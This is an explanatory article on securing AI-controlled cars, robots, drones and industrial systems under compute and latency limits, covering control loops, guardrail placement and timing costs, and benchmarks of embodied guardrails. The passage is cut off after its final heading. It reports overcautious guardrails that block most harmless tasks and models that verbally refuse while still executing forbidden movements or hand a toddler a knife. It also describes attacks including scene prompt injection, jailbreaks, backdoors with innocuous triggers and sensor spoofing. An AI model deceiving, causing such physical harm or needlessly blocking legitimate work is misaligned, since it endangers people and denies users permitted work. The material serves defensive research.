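# Security of AI-controlled cars, robots, drones and industrial systems under tight limits on computing and time

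## How AI-controlled machines work and where a guardrail can sit

Self-driving cars, robot arms, drones and automated plants sense their surroundings, compute a response and then move something. Engineers used to write the rules for that response by hand, but in many machines part of the software now consists of learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Examples are an object detector that marks pedestrians in a camera image and a neural network that turns the image directly into a steering angle. The security of these machines covers deliberate attempts to make them misbehave and the defences against those attempts. Much of it carries over from the security of ordinary software and chatbots, but here a wrong output causes a wrong physical movement, and the right output has to arrive within a fraction of a second, usually from a small computer on board.

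The time limit also affects defences. A guardrail is any check outside the main model that can block, change or stop what the model does, and it often shares the model's processor, memory and battery. Many engineers and researchers argue that this favours the attacker, because a machine with limited computing power has little left for checks. The strength of this argument depends mainly on where in the machine a check runs and how long it may take there.

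### From camera to brake

When an AI-controlled car brakes for a pedestrian, the process starts with a camera frame. An object detector locates the pedestrian in the frame, and tracking software compares it with earlier frames to work out the pedestrian's direction and speed. A planner then chooses a path and speed for the car, and a controller converts these into a steering angle and a brake pressure. The brakes slow the car, which changes the next camera frame, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this cycle of sensing, deciding and acting the control loop. Its latency is the time from an input, such as the camera frame, to the response it produces. Its deadline is the time by which a result must arrive to be useful, however accurate that result is.

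Most machines run several control loops at once, including a slow one that decides where to go and a fast one that carries out that decision. A quadcopter, for example, stays level only because a flight controller corrects the speed of its propellers hundreds of times a second. The camera-based navigation that picks its route can run far more slowly. The rates below are round figures from ordinary engineering practice, and individual machines vary.

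| Machine | Loop that decides | Loop that moves the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 10 to 30 times a second (object detection, path planning) | about 100 times a second (steering, brakes) |
| Robot arm | 1 to 50 times a second (choice of the next movements) | 500 to 1,000 times a second (joint motors) |
| Drone | 10 to 50 times a second (navigation, obstacle avoidance) | 250 to 1,000 times a second (tilt, propeller speed) |
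| Plant controller | once a second to once in several minutes (targets for level, temperature, flow) | 10 to 100 times a second (reading sensors, switching valves and pumps) |

Learned components mostly work in the loop that decides what the machine does, while conventional code runs the loop that moves it. So if a drone's detector stalls for a tenth of a second, the drone stays level but keeps following its last command. That may be harmless over a field but is riskier between buildings.

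### Where the learned components sit

In the most traditional design, only perception is learned. The detector outputs a list of objects with their positions and speeds, and hand-written software uses the list to plan. Engineers can read the list, log it and test it against a second sensor. Other cars use a single network to turn camera images into steering commands. This network may drive more smoothly, but it produces no object list, so an outside check can use only the image and the steering command.

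A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot motions. In the usual design, described in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a visual encoder turns the images into numbers, a language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into movement. Some decoders produce the movement piece by piece, the way a chatbot produces words, which is slow for a machine that needs many commands a second. To call the large model less often, many VLAs output a chunk of future movements at once, and the robot carries these out before the model processes another image. If a chunk holds *H* movements and the robot performs *f* a second, the model processes no new image for *H/f* seconds. With 25 movements at 50 a second, a hand could enter the workspace and not affect the plan for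 up to half a second. VLAs are also used for driving. *Google and Boston Dynamics teams team up*, a DeepLearning.AI news round-up, describes Nvidia's Alpamayo 1, a driving model with 10 billion parameters that outputs its reasoning for unusual traffic situations.

Many humanoid robots add another model above the VLA. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes this "dual-system" design, in which a reasoning model writes a high-level plan and a VLA converts it into low-level commands. The planner can be a general language model running in a distant data centre, but this is slower. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, attributes the long gaps between a language model's commands to the model's slow reasoning and the internet connection.

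In an industrial plant, operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that control physical equipment, runs the pumps, valves and power switches, mostly with conventional code. The learned component is often an anomaly detector that monitors the plant without controlling it. It has learned from past data which pressures, flows and valve positions normally occur together, and it raises an alarm when a combination doesn't fit. The detector counts as a guardrail if its alarm automatically triggers a response, such as shutting down a pump, but if the alarm only turns on a light in a control room, the operator is the guardrail.

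### General models at the controls in late 2026

Google DeepMind released a new VLA on 10 November 2026, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, describes as the company's most capable. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports a proof-of-concept trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Humanoid robots picked up loose metal brackets and placed them in the right containers. A reasoning model tracked the workflow while the VLA moved the robots' arms and hands, and 96% of attempts succeeded. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), notes that the company gave neither the number of attempts nor the pace of the line, so outsiders cannot judge how reliable the 96% figure is.

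General language models not built for robots can now do some of this work. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave such models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model practised each task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes over ten tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, but 90 episodes of loading a dishwasher left only five dishes in the rack, and no model ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes a general Google model controlling a real four-legged Spot robot with an arm. The task was to step on a bin's pedal and throw cans away, and the model practised on a simulated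 copy of the bin that it had built itself.

These results depend heavily on what sits between the model and the motors. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for risky abilities, found that they mostly fail when they control the joints directly and do much better when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move. The AEI Team's *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey that ranks robots on a scale from remote control to full autonomy, found no evidence of sustained, unattended operation across a broad, validated range of work.

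### What an attacker can reach

Li and colleagues write a VLA as a conditional probability, π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *o*, *l*). This is the chance that the model outputs action *a*, given the observations *o* (camera images and often joint positions) and the instruction *l*. The symbol θ stands for the numbers in the model that training has fixed. The notation is useful for sorting attackers by which of these quantities they can change.

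An attacker with access to the scene can change *o* without touching the machine. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a learned component err, and an adversarial patch is a printed version placed in the scene. Plain words may be enough to attack a model that can read. Scene prompt injection means placing text or images in the surroundings that a model treats as an instruction. Li and colleagues describe work in which printed signs diverted a robot from its task without any manipulation of pixels. They also cite attacks that only move objects a robot uses as landmarks.

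An attacker with access to the sensors can also change *o*, at a later point in the process. Spoofing means feeding a sensor a false signal, such as fake satellite positioning or fake laser echoes, so that it wrongly measures a scene that hasn't changed. The attacker needs a transmitter or a light source and generally has to be within range.

Anyone who can speak or type to the machine controls *l*. This may be a customer, a passer-by, or anyone who gets hold of the app. A jailbreak is an instruction worded so that a model carries out a request it was trained to refuse.

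An attacker with access to the training data or the model file can change θ, usually to plant a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. According to Li and colleagues, a small share of doctored demonstrations can be enough to plant one, and the robot still performs its normal tasks well. The trigger need not look suspicious. In one attack they review, it is an ordinary object in view, and in another, the position of the robot's joints at the start of a task.

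The remaining point of attack is the network, meaning the cables, radio links and remote-access services that connect the machine's parts to each other and to the outside. An attacker there can overwrite *a*, so that the motors receive a command the model did not compute. This attack bypasses the model, whereas attacks through *o*, *l* and θ fool or corrupt it. If a stranger drives a robot through a maintenance port with a factory password, the incident is evidence of weak password security, and extra training of the model would not have prevented it. An intruder on the network might instead falsify the camera stream, and the model would then err just as it would when shown an adversarial patch.

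A latency attack, an input that makes a model do so much more work that its answer comes too late, fits the scheme less well. It works through *o* or *l*, but the answer may have nothing wrong with it except that it is late, which would be only a nuisance on a machine with no deadline.

### Four places for a guardrail

The earliest place for a guardrail is at the instruction, before the machine moves. A check there can be slow because it runs once per order instead of once per camera frame. It may be a semantic guardrail, which judges the meaning of an instruction, scene or plan, usually with a language or vision-language model. A guardrail that receives only the text can stop an order to hurt somebody, but it has no information about the room, where a harmlessly worded order can still cause harm. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested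 five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always safe in the written version. When controlling the robot, one of the smaller models brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, often because it failed to understand the surroundings. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the 30% rate is not an estimate of everyday risk, but it does show that approving the text of an order gives little assurance that the robot's action will be safe.

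The main model's training to refuse harmful requests is not a guardrail in the sense used here, because it is part of the model being checked. Its effectiveness also varies a great deal. 凤凰网 reports that Gemini 4 Argon withstood 99.5% of a set of jailbreak prompts for robots, against 82% for an earlier Google model. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a test on real two-armed robots in which three other models were given five openly hazardous tasks over 300 trials. They explicitly refused 22 times, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. The two tests used different models and requests, so their results do not contradict each other. Li and colleagues also describe models that refuse in words while producing the forbidden movement, because training had made their words safe without changing their movements.

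The next place for a guardrail is the plan. Here it checks the list of intended steps, and with a vision-language model it can compare them with the camera image. RoboGuard, one of the systems that Li and colleagues review, turns a rule such as "stay away from the laptop" into a formal condition: at every moment, the distance between gripper and laptop must exceed a set value. Checking the plan gives the clearest picture of what the machine is about to do. But checks that reason with large models run only about once a second, so they miss whatever happens in between. They also depend on the camera, so a spoofed or doctored image can mislead both the check and the model that controls the machine. Some machines have no written plan to check, such as those in which a network turns camera images directly into steering commands.

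Further along, a safety filter, which many papers call a shield, checks each motion command against physical limits and replaces any that break them. Li and colleagues put the usual rate at about 100 times a second. The filter considers only positions, speeds, distances and forces, not what an action means, so it allows a knife to move slowly towards a toddler if the knife stays well clear of every obstacle. If a learned detector or a spoofed laser scanner supplies wrong distances, the filter applies a correct rule to false data. The survey also describes a backdoor that adds a slow drift inside an action chunk, accelerating so gently that detectors looking for physically odd movements do not react. Cautious filters also often block good movements near a limit, and their repeated corrections can push the robot into positions that its training data never covered.

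The hard-wired limit is the last guardrail in the chain. Examples are an emergency-stop button that cuts motor power through a relay, a light barrier around a robot cell, and a relief valve on a tank. Each responds to one quantity, whatever caused it to change, and does not prevent harm that occurs within the limit. But it works without the main computer, and an intruder on the network cannot reprogram it. Commands injected between the safety filter and the motors bypass every software check, leaving only the hard-wired limit to stop them.

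A stop function in the AI model is no substitute for a safety-rated system. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that its robot models can detect a person entering the work area and are designed to stop, but that this feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### Why refusing is not always safe

When a guardrail blocks a command or responds too late, a moving machine must still send something to its motors, whereas a chatbot can refuse a request by simply printing a sentence. What the machine does in these cases is called its fallback, which may be braking or handing over to a simpler controller.

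Holding still is usually a good fallback for a robot arm on a factory bench, unless the arm is pressing someone against a table. A car that stops dead in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. To reach the hard shoulder, it must keep sensing its surroundings and steering for some time, perhaps with the same components that the guardrail has just flagged as unreliable. A drone that cuts its motors falls. It can hover while the battery lasts, land if the ground below is clear, or fly home if its satellite position is reliable, but spoofing of that position may be what triggered the alarm. Stopping an industrial plant can also create hazards, though they develop more slowly. A reactor can need cooling long after the feed has stopped, and shutting one valve may raise the pressure behind it.

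Handing control to a person also takes time. On the AEI Team's scale, the robots now moving out of the laboratory don't need constant supervision, but a human has to step in on request "within a time budget". A stalled warehouse robot can wait for help, but a drone two seconds from a wall needs an onboard fallback that is ready to run and has computing time reserved for it.

An attacker can also try to trigger the fallback. Li and colleagues describe altered images that make a VLA freeze and ignore further instructions. A guardrail that halts the machine at every suspicious image lets an attacker stop it with less effort, because the image only has to look suspicious. The halt interrupts production in a robot cell, and it fully achieves the aim of an attacker who wants a lorry stationary in a motorway tunnel.

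## What a safety check costs in time, memory and distance

A guardrail that must approve a command before it reaches the motors adds its own latency to the control loop, and a moving machine covers ground in the meantime. For a car, the conversion from time to distance is simple. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, give the stopping distance as

*d* = *v*²/(2*a*) + *vL*

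where *v* is the speed, *a* the deceleration under braking and *L* the latency from sensor to brakes. The first term is the braking distance, which no computer can shorten. The second is the distance the car covers before the brakes respond.

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with firm braking of 7 m/s², the first term is about 13.8 m, and the second adds 1.4 m for every 100 ms of latency. If a car would otherwise have stopped just short of a pedestrian, an extra 100 ms of latency means it reaches the pedestrian with 1.4 m of braking still to do, at a speed of √(2*a* · *vL*), or about 16 km/h. With an extra 500 ms, the speed is about 35 km/h.

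Latency also affects steering, because the car turns while the computer is still working on an old image. In Weng and Yun's simulated drives, control broke down sharply at a delay of around 150 ms. Around factory robots, latency matters because a person may reach toward the machine. ISO 13855, the standard for placing light barriers near machines, assumes that a hand at close range moves at 2 m/s, so the barrier must be 20 cm farther from the robot for each additional 100 ms of latency.

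The *L* in the formula has to include the wait for the next check. A guardrail that checks the scene once a second may need only 50 ms per check, but if a pedestrian steps out just after it captures an image, it reacts more than a second later.

### Reading a model from memory

A guardrail's latency depends heavily on the model inside it. Language models, and many of the VLAs built on them, produce their output in tokens. A token is a fragment of a word in a chatbot, but in a VLA it can be one number in a movement. A robot arm typically needs seven of these numbers per movement: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. To produce each token, the processor must fetch all the model's parameters (the numbers set in training) from memory. The minimum time per token is therefore the model's size in bytes divided by the memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the processor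 can fetch each second.

A model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits (2 bytes) each takes up 14 GB of memory. The Jetson AGX Orin, an NVIDIA computer common in research robots, has a memory bandwidth of about 204 GB/s, so reading the whole model to produce one token takes about 69 ms. Seven tokens take about half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 6.7 m. A guardrail with 1 billion parameters at 8 bits takes up 1 GB and needs about 5 ms per token on the same computer. The table repeats the calculation for other computers. The bandwidths of the onboard computers come from NVIDIA's *back to school* product page, and that of the data-centre chip comes from *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026).

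| Computer | Memory bandwidth | 7-billion model, one token | 7-billion model, seven tokens | 1-billion guardrail, one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano | 102 GB/s | does not fit in 8 GB | does not fit in 8 GB | 9.8 ms |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 204 GB/s | 69 ms | 480 ms | 4.9 ms |
| Jetson AGX Thor | 273 GB/s | 51 ms | 360 ms | 3.7 ms |
| B100 (data centre) | 8,000 GB/s | 1.8 ms | 12 ms | 0.13 ms |

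Measurements roughly match this calculation for models that generate their movements token by token. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 open VLAs on Thor. One of them, VLA-0, generates 208 tokens for each chunk of movements. Its parameters fill 7.5 GB, so the calculation predicts 27 ms per token and 5.7 seconds per chunk, compared with a measured 6.3 seconds. Many newer VLAs instead refine a whole chunk in a few passes through a small part of the model, and the fastest in the test took 77 ms. The number of parameters explained at most 15% of the variation in latency, because the number of passes mattered much more.

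A guardrail may need to output only one token, a yes or a no, but it must first process the camera images and the instruction. The speed of this step is often limited by arithmetic rather than memory. A common rule of thumb is two operations per parameter for each input token. Jiang and colleagues count 800 input tokens for three camera images and a short instruction, so a 1-billion-parameter guardrail would need 1.6 trillion operations. The *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) assumes that Orin can sustain about 17 trillion 16-bit operations a second, at which rate processing the input takes 93 ms. *Characterizing VLA Models* (Vishwanathan, Subramanian and Raghunathan, 2026) gives the same chip a peak throughput more than twice as high, which would cut the time to about 40 ms. Both times are far longer than the 5 ms needed to generate the answer.

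Even a smaller model has this delay. *LiteVLA-H* (Williams, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) ran a drone model with 256 million parameters on Orin. Fetching those parameters once should take at most 2.5 ms, but the model took 47.8 ms to process its input, and each further output token added 1.4 ms. So a shorter answer saves a guardrail of this kind little time. Fewer or smaller images would save more, but the guardrail might then miss something in the scene.

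### Why real machines are slower

These calculations give the least time a chip could take. Jiang and colleagues compared their calculations with a carefully tuned program on a desktop graphics card, and the program reached 73% to 83% of the theoretical speed. Less specialised software can fall further short. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) reports a theoretical minimum of 108 ms for its model on a desktop card and a measured median of 225 ms.

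*Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) surveys further difficulties that onboard computers face. Most of its figures come from other papers and different machines, so multiplying them together would make no sense, but they give an idea of the size of each effect.

The first difficulty is shared memory. A desktop graphics card has its own memory, but on a robot's chip the processors and sensors all use the same memory, so every camera frame reduces the bandwidth available to the model. Grover and colleagues report that background data traffic on Orin-class computers cut VLA throughput by 15% to 30%. Some motion-generating models ran about 30 times a second on their own but only 6 to 12 times a second under a realistic sensor load. A 14 GB model also almost fills the 16 GB version of the smaller Orin NX, leaving about 2 GB for the operating system, the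 sensor data and any guardrail.

When a chip gets too hot, it lowers its clock speed, and the survey cites sustained throughput up to 60% lower than from a cold start. At that rate, the half-second for seven tokens would become 1.2 seconds. Short benchmarks can miss this slowdown because heat builds up over minutes. Xu and colleagues, for example, limited the timed runs of each model to 90 seconds. On a drone, the extra computing also drains the battery that powers the propellers, and another 10 to 15 watts can shorten a flight by several minutes.

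Launch overhead is the time the main processor needs to start each small calculation on the graphics processor. On Orin, it can account for 30% to 60% of the latency when a model generates tokens. The share is probably larger for small guardrails, because their individual calculations are short. Better software can greatly reduce this overhead. Xu and colleagues used a compiler to cut the launches in one VLA, π<sub>0.5</sub>, from about 13,000 to 15. Together with a faster number format, this made the model 2.5 times as fast.

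Jitter is the variation in latency from one run to the next. Standard Linux does not guarantee when a program will run, and the survey reports interruptions of 5 to 20 ms on Jetson computers. In 20 ms, the car at 50 km/h travels only 28 cm, but a joint controller that runs 500 times a second goes through ten cycles. Designers therefore have to plan for the slow runs. If a guardrail usually takes 40 ms but misses its 50 ms deadline once in a thousand checks, a machine that runs 20 checks a second would go into its fallback every 50 seconds on average. A longer deadline would avoid most of these stops but increase the stopping distance.

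### Cheaper ways to check

The most direct way to reduce the time and memory a guardrail needs is to use a smaller model or store its parameters in fewer bits. Xu and colleagues made two VLAs 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast by switching from 16 bits to 8 or 4. At 8 bits, the movements were almost identical to the originals, with a cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) of at least 0.998. At 4 bits it could drop to 0.93, so a guardrail that passes its tests at 16 bits would need testing again at 4. Small models also have less room for general knowledge. When Williams and colleagues trained their drone model only on flying, it scored 0.42 out of 1 for understanding aerial scenes, against 0.80 when the training also included scene descriptions and general image questions. A small guardrail may therefore recognise few hazards beyond those in its training data. Where only physical limits need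 checking, a safety filter uses even less time and memory.

The guardrail and the main model can also run in parallel. If the command waits for both, the latency is the longer of the two times instead of their sum. On a single chip, this saving can disappear if memory bandwidth limits both models. The chip still has to fetch 15 GB to produce one token from each, which takes about 74 ms on Orin whether the jobs overlap or not. Running them in parallel helps more when they need different resources, for instance when the guardrail is doing arithmetic on its input while the main model waits for memory. A second chip avoids the conflict but adds cost, weight and heat. NVIDIA also lets users divide Thor's graphics processor into isolated parts with dedicated resources, which makes the guardrail's timing more predictable but leaves less of the chip for the main model.

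In some designs, the robot starts to move without waiting for the guardrail, which interrupts if it finds a problem. An arm moving at 1 m/s will have travelled 10 cm if the verdict comes 100 ms late, which may be acceptable in an empty workspace. This approach doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as letting go of a glass. The guardrail's priority on the computer also matters. Williams and colleagues propose that their drone produce a scene description on every third control cycle, but skip or delay it whenever a movement command is due. That is reasonable for captions that an operator reads, but a guardrail on the same schedule would be the first task skipped or delayed when the computer was busiest.

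A less demanding kind of parallel check runs the main model several times at once. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) reports that producing five candidate movements together on Orin took 3.5% to 12.1% longer than producing one. A guardrail could compare the candidates and stop the robot if they disagreed. But all five come from the same model and the same image, so an adversarial patch that corrupts one would probably corrupt the others.

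A guardrail can also check a whole chunk of movements at once. A 150 ms check of a chunk of 25 movements works out at only 6 ms per movement. Longer chunks also add little to the main model's latency. Jiang and colleagues calculated that, on a data-centre chip, going from 50 movements to 250 would add just 11%. But longer chunks slow the reaction to anything new. Xu and colleagues count a model as keeping up if it produces movements at least as fast as a simulated robot uses them, which is 20 a second. Of the 19 configurations they tested on Thor, 10 kept up. At that rate, though, a chunk of 50 movements lasts 2.5 seconds, and the check holds only for the scene at the start of the chunk.

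The last option is to send the data to a server. Jiang and colleagues calculated that π<sub>0</sub>, a VLA with 2.7 billion parameters, has a latency of 53 ms on an onboard Thor computer. With a B100 in a nearby server, the latency was 8 ms over the latest Wi-Fi, 28 ms over 5G and 73 ms over 4G. A remote check can therefore be faster than an onboard one. With a 4G connection to a distant data centre, the latency was 273 ms, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 3.8 m. Sending new images before the old answers return gives more answers per second, but each answer still takes just as long to arrive.

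The calculation assumes steady connections, with a basic delay of 3.5 ms for Wi-Fi 6. Grover and colleagues cite round trips of 30 to 80 ms on the same kind of network, enough to cancel much or all of the server's advantage. A remote guardrail also stops working when the machine loses coverage or someone jams the signal, so the machine still needs an onboard fallback. The remote guardrail also requires sending camera images off the machine, over a connection that gives intruders another way in. These drawbacks matter less for checking the instruction, because that check can be slow.

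### What faster chips would change

Newer chips have so far only partly eased this problem, because arithmetic speed has grown much faster than memory speed. Vishwanathan and colleagues ran the same 7-billion-parameter VLA on Orin and on its successor, Thor. Thor has five times the computing power but ran the model only 1.4 times as fast, close to the 1.34-fold increase in memory bandwidth.

The next products don't change this much. NVIDIA plans to release a smaller Thor module, the T3000, in the first quarter of 2027, again with 273 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The company says it matches the inference performance of the current top module on language and robot models with less than half the nominal computing power, which again suggests that memory bandwidth limits speed. NVIDIA says the version for cars has the same bandwidth and uses up to 350 watts. *Tesla doubles down on custom AI chips*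 (Lee, 2026) reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, says the company's coming AI5 chip could deliver two to three times the performance per watt of NVIDIA's products at about a tenth of the cost. That is the seller's own forecast, and performance per watt is a poor guide to how fast the chip can read a model from memory.

Faster memory is more expensive and uses more power. The desktop card in the lunar rover study has 1,792 GB/s of memory bandwidth, more than six times Thor's, but draws up to 575 watts, compared with Thor's 130. A data centre can also fetch a model from memory once to serve many users' requests. A car has to process its own camera frames one at a time, as Altamura (2025) points out in *Hardware Solutions for Vision Language Models in Autonomous Driving*, and its computer should not cost as much as the car. Memory has also become scarce. Tesla has cut the planned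 memory of its AI6 robot chip from 216 GB to 144 GB to secure enough parts, according to 박 (2026) in *메모리 부족에 옵티머스 '다이어트'…AI6 D램 216→144GB*. Musk expects little loss of performance because bandwidth, which stays the same, is the tighter limit.

Still, the reply is partly right. In Xu and colleagues' tests, software alone cut π<sub>0.5</sub>'s time on Thor from 318 ms to 44 ms, a bigger gain than the other study found from moving from Orin to Thor. So far, the fastest software supports only two of their 18 models. Guardrails that give one-word answers spend most of their time on arithmetic, so they also stand to gain more from new chips than VLAs that write long outputs. If Thor sustained 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, the share assumed above for Orin, the 1-billion-parameter guardrail would read its input in about 16 ms instead of 93 ms. The car would then travel about 20 cm during the check.

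Better hardware could make the delay from a guardrail of fixed size small enough for many uses. But designers may use the gains to run a larger main model instead. Jiang and colleagues calculate that enlarging π<sub>0</sub> from 2.7 to 9.1 billion parameters would reduce its rate on Thor from 19 runs a second to 3.9. Whether any time remains for a guardrail therefore depends on design choices as much as on hardware.

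### The same problem in ordinary network security

Security engineers faced similar limits before anyone put a language model in a robot. The computers for a car's brakes, steering and engine exchange messages, called frames, over a shared pair of wires known as a CAN bus. Under the ISO 11898-1 standard, a classic CAN frame carries at most 8 bytes of data and has no field that proves who sent it. An intruder with access to the bus can therefore send frames that appear to come from the brake computer.

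With a digital signature, the sender signs data with a private key and any receiver can verify it with the matching public key. Even a compact modern signature takes up 64 bytes, and a frame on a car's classic CAN bus carries at most 8, so each frame of data would need eight more for its signature. A full frame is at least 111 bits long, including headers and spacing, so nine frames take about 2 ms on a typical bus running at 500,000 bits a second. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves less than 3 cm in that time, which is tolerable, but the extra frames would push a bus that was 30% full to 270% of its capacity.

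Carmakers can instead use a message authentication code (MAC), a short value that sender and receiver each compute from the message with a shared secret key. AUTOSAR, an industry body that standardises car software, defines a version for small frames in its Secure Onboard Communication specification. It shortens the code to 24 bits and adds 8 bits of a counter to stop an intruder from replaying an old message. Together these take up 4 of the frame's 8 data bytes. A random guess at the shortened code has about a 1 in 17 million chance of being right, which is much higher than for a full-length code. The newer CAN FD standard allows 64 bytes of data per frame, all of which a single signature would fill.

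In electrical substations, time is the tighter limit. When a protection relay detects a short circuit, it sends a message telling circuit breakers to cut the power. The IEC 61850-5 standard allows 3 ms for the most urgent of these messages to get from one device's software to another's. The 2007 edition of the accompanying security standard, IEC 62351-6, specified RSA digital signatures, but the small processors in relays could take more than 3 ms to compute one. Measurements of current and voltage leave even less time, because a device on a 50 Hz grid commonly sends 4,000 of them a second, or one every 0.25 ms.

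The 2020 edition provides for MACs instead, which relays can compute much faster. MACs give weaker proof of origin, because all devices in a group hold the same key. A receiver can tell that some member of the group sent a message but not which one, and an intruder who takes over one relay can forge messages from the others. Current processors can compute an elliptic-curve signature in well under a millisecond, but utilities often keep their relays for 20 years or more.

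## Measured costs of guardrails

Studies have measured how fast guardrails run in practice, and some also measure how much harm they prevent and how much harmless work they block. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, testing six guardrails on the same simulated household robot.

### Six guardrails on one robot

A language model, GPT-4o in the main test and DeepSeek-V3.2 in a repeat, planned the robot's actions from a list of 17 skills. The researchers gave it 300 harmless household tasks and 300 harmful ones, with risks such as fire, electric shock and poisoning, and disguised the harmful ones with five kinds of jailbreak. They measured the hazard success rate (the share of harmful attempts in which the harmful outcome occurs) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless instructions that the guardrail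 wrongly blocks).

The six guardrails work in different ways. AgentSpec compares each action with fixed rules just before the robot carries it out. Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard are single models trained to recognise danger, and the researchers tested each model on both the instruction and the finished plan. MADRA has several language-model agents debate the instruction. RoboGuard, the plan checker described earlier, uses a language model to adapt its rules to the scene. RoboSafe uses a language model to reason about every action.

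The table gives results for the GPT-4o planner, with the learned guardrails given only text. An asterisk marks a false positive rate from the DeepSeek repeat. The times cover the guardrail's own work during one harmless task.

| Guardrail | What it checks | Hazard success rate | False positive rate | Guardrail time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.74% | – | – |
| AgentSpec | each action | 35.55% | 3.36% | about 0 s |
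| RoboGuard | plan | 23.85% | 3.34%* | 7.59 s |
| Llama Guard | plan | 21.18% | 21.67% | 0.1–0.6 s |
| Llama Guard | instruction | 20.10% | 2.68% | 0.1–0.6 s |
| EMBGuard | instruction | 19.72% | 18.06%* | 0.1–0.6 s |
| EMBGuard | plan | 19.62% | 31.10% | 0.1–0.6 s |
| MADRA | instruction | 13.41% | 5.67%* | 9.72 s |
| RoboSafe | each action | 5.75% | 91.00% | 22.81 s |

AgentSpec added almost no overhead and prevented about a quarter of the harm. Llama Guard, which checked only the instruction, prevented more than half of the harm. It added a fraction of a second of delay and raised few false alarms, but one attack in five still succeeded.

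RoboSafe's hazard success rate is by far the lowest, and close to the 4.78% average that its developers reported in *RoboSafe* (2025). But RoboSafe intervened in 91% of the harmless tasks and 93% of the attacks, so it barely distinguished between them. The robot completed 11% of its harmless tasks with RoboSafe, compared with 65% without a guardrail. Stopping 91% of all tasks at random before the first action would have cut the hazard success rate to about 4.3%.

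Random stopping is therefore a useful baseline for any guardrail that intervenes often. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used it to test Safe-Guard, a small learned check for robot arms. In simulation, hazards occurred in 21.3% of trials without a check and in 18.8% when the robot rejected movements at random. Safe-Guard reduced this to 6.3% while rejecting the same share of movements.

RoboGuard's results are harder to interpret. Its bypass rate, the share of harmful attempts in which the guardrail never intervenes, was 82%. Intervening in the other 18% could lower the hazard success rate by at most 18 percentage points, but the rate fell by 24. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to RoboGuard sending rejected plans back for revision. That would explain the gap if the benchmark counted an attempt as a bypass whenever the revised plan passed. In that case, the low false positive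 rate may also leave out harmless plans that RoboGuard first rejected.

The choice of planner mattered more for some guardrails than for others. With DeepSeek as the planner, Llama Guard's results on the instruction hardly changed, while MADRA's hazard success rate rose to 24.60% and RoboSafe's to 15.07%. The researchers suggest that MADRA did worse because some attacks adapt their wording to the planner. But MADRA's bypass rate also rose from 30% to 61% on an attack that only puts an invented context in front of the instruction. Perhaps the language models inside MADRA changed along with the planner. If so, this kind of guardrail would probably also get worse with a model small enough to run on a robot.

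The simulator also makes slow guardrails look better than they would in practice, because it normally pauses between actions. In a real kitchen, a pan of oil would keep heating during the 23 seconds RoboSafe takes to reason. Some of the hazard figures also depend on GPT-4o's own assessment of the outcome, because the benchmark had no fixed end state for those tasks.

### Why the camera image weakened the learned guardrails

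In this benchmark, adding the robot's camera image made Llama Guard and EMBGuard miss more attacks with both planners, whether the guardrails checked the instruction or the plan. EMBGuard's bypass rate on instructions rose from 33% to 64%, and Llama Guard's hazard success rate on plans rose from 21% to 34%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the image weakens the effect of warning signs in the text. They think the model leans towards a verdict of "safe" because most of what the camera shows is an ordinary kitchen or living room. False positive rates also fell, which supports this explanation. When Llama Guard checked plans, adding the image cut its interventions by 39% on attacks and by 46% on harmless tasks, so the image did little to help it separate dangerous tasks from safe ones.

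*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of the effect in a test without jailbreaks. The test used pairs of scenes that require the same movement, such as pushing an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. General vision-language models had to identify which instructions were dangerous. When a 32-billion-parameter model received the image as well as the text, it caught 83% of hazards instead of 92%, but its false positives fell from 25% to 14%. With the image alone, it caught only 24% of hazards. Including the image may therefore be worthwhile for plainly worded orders, even though the model misses more hazards. No attacker tampered with the images in either test.

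The same 32-billion-parameter model caught every electrical and fire hazard but none of the threats to property, such as throwing valuables away. Each query took 3.04 s on average over an internet connection. Chen and colleagues therefore queried the model at the start of a task and then about every 20 control steps, and used the latest verdict in between.

### Why a later check acts later

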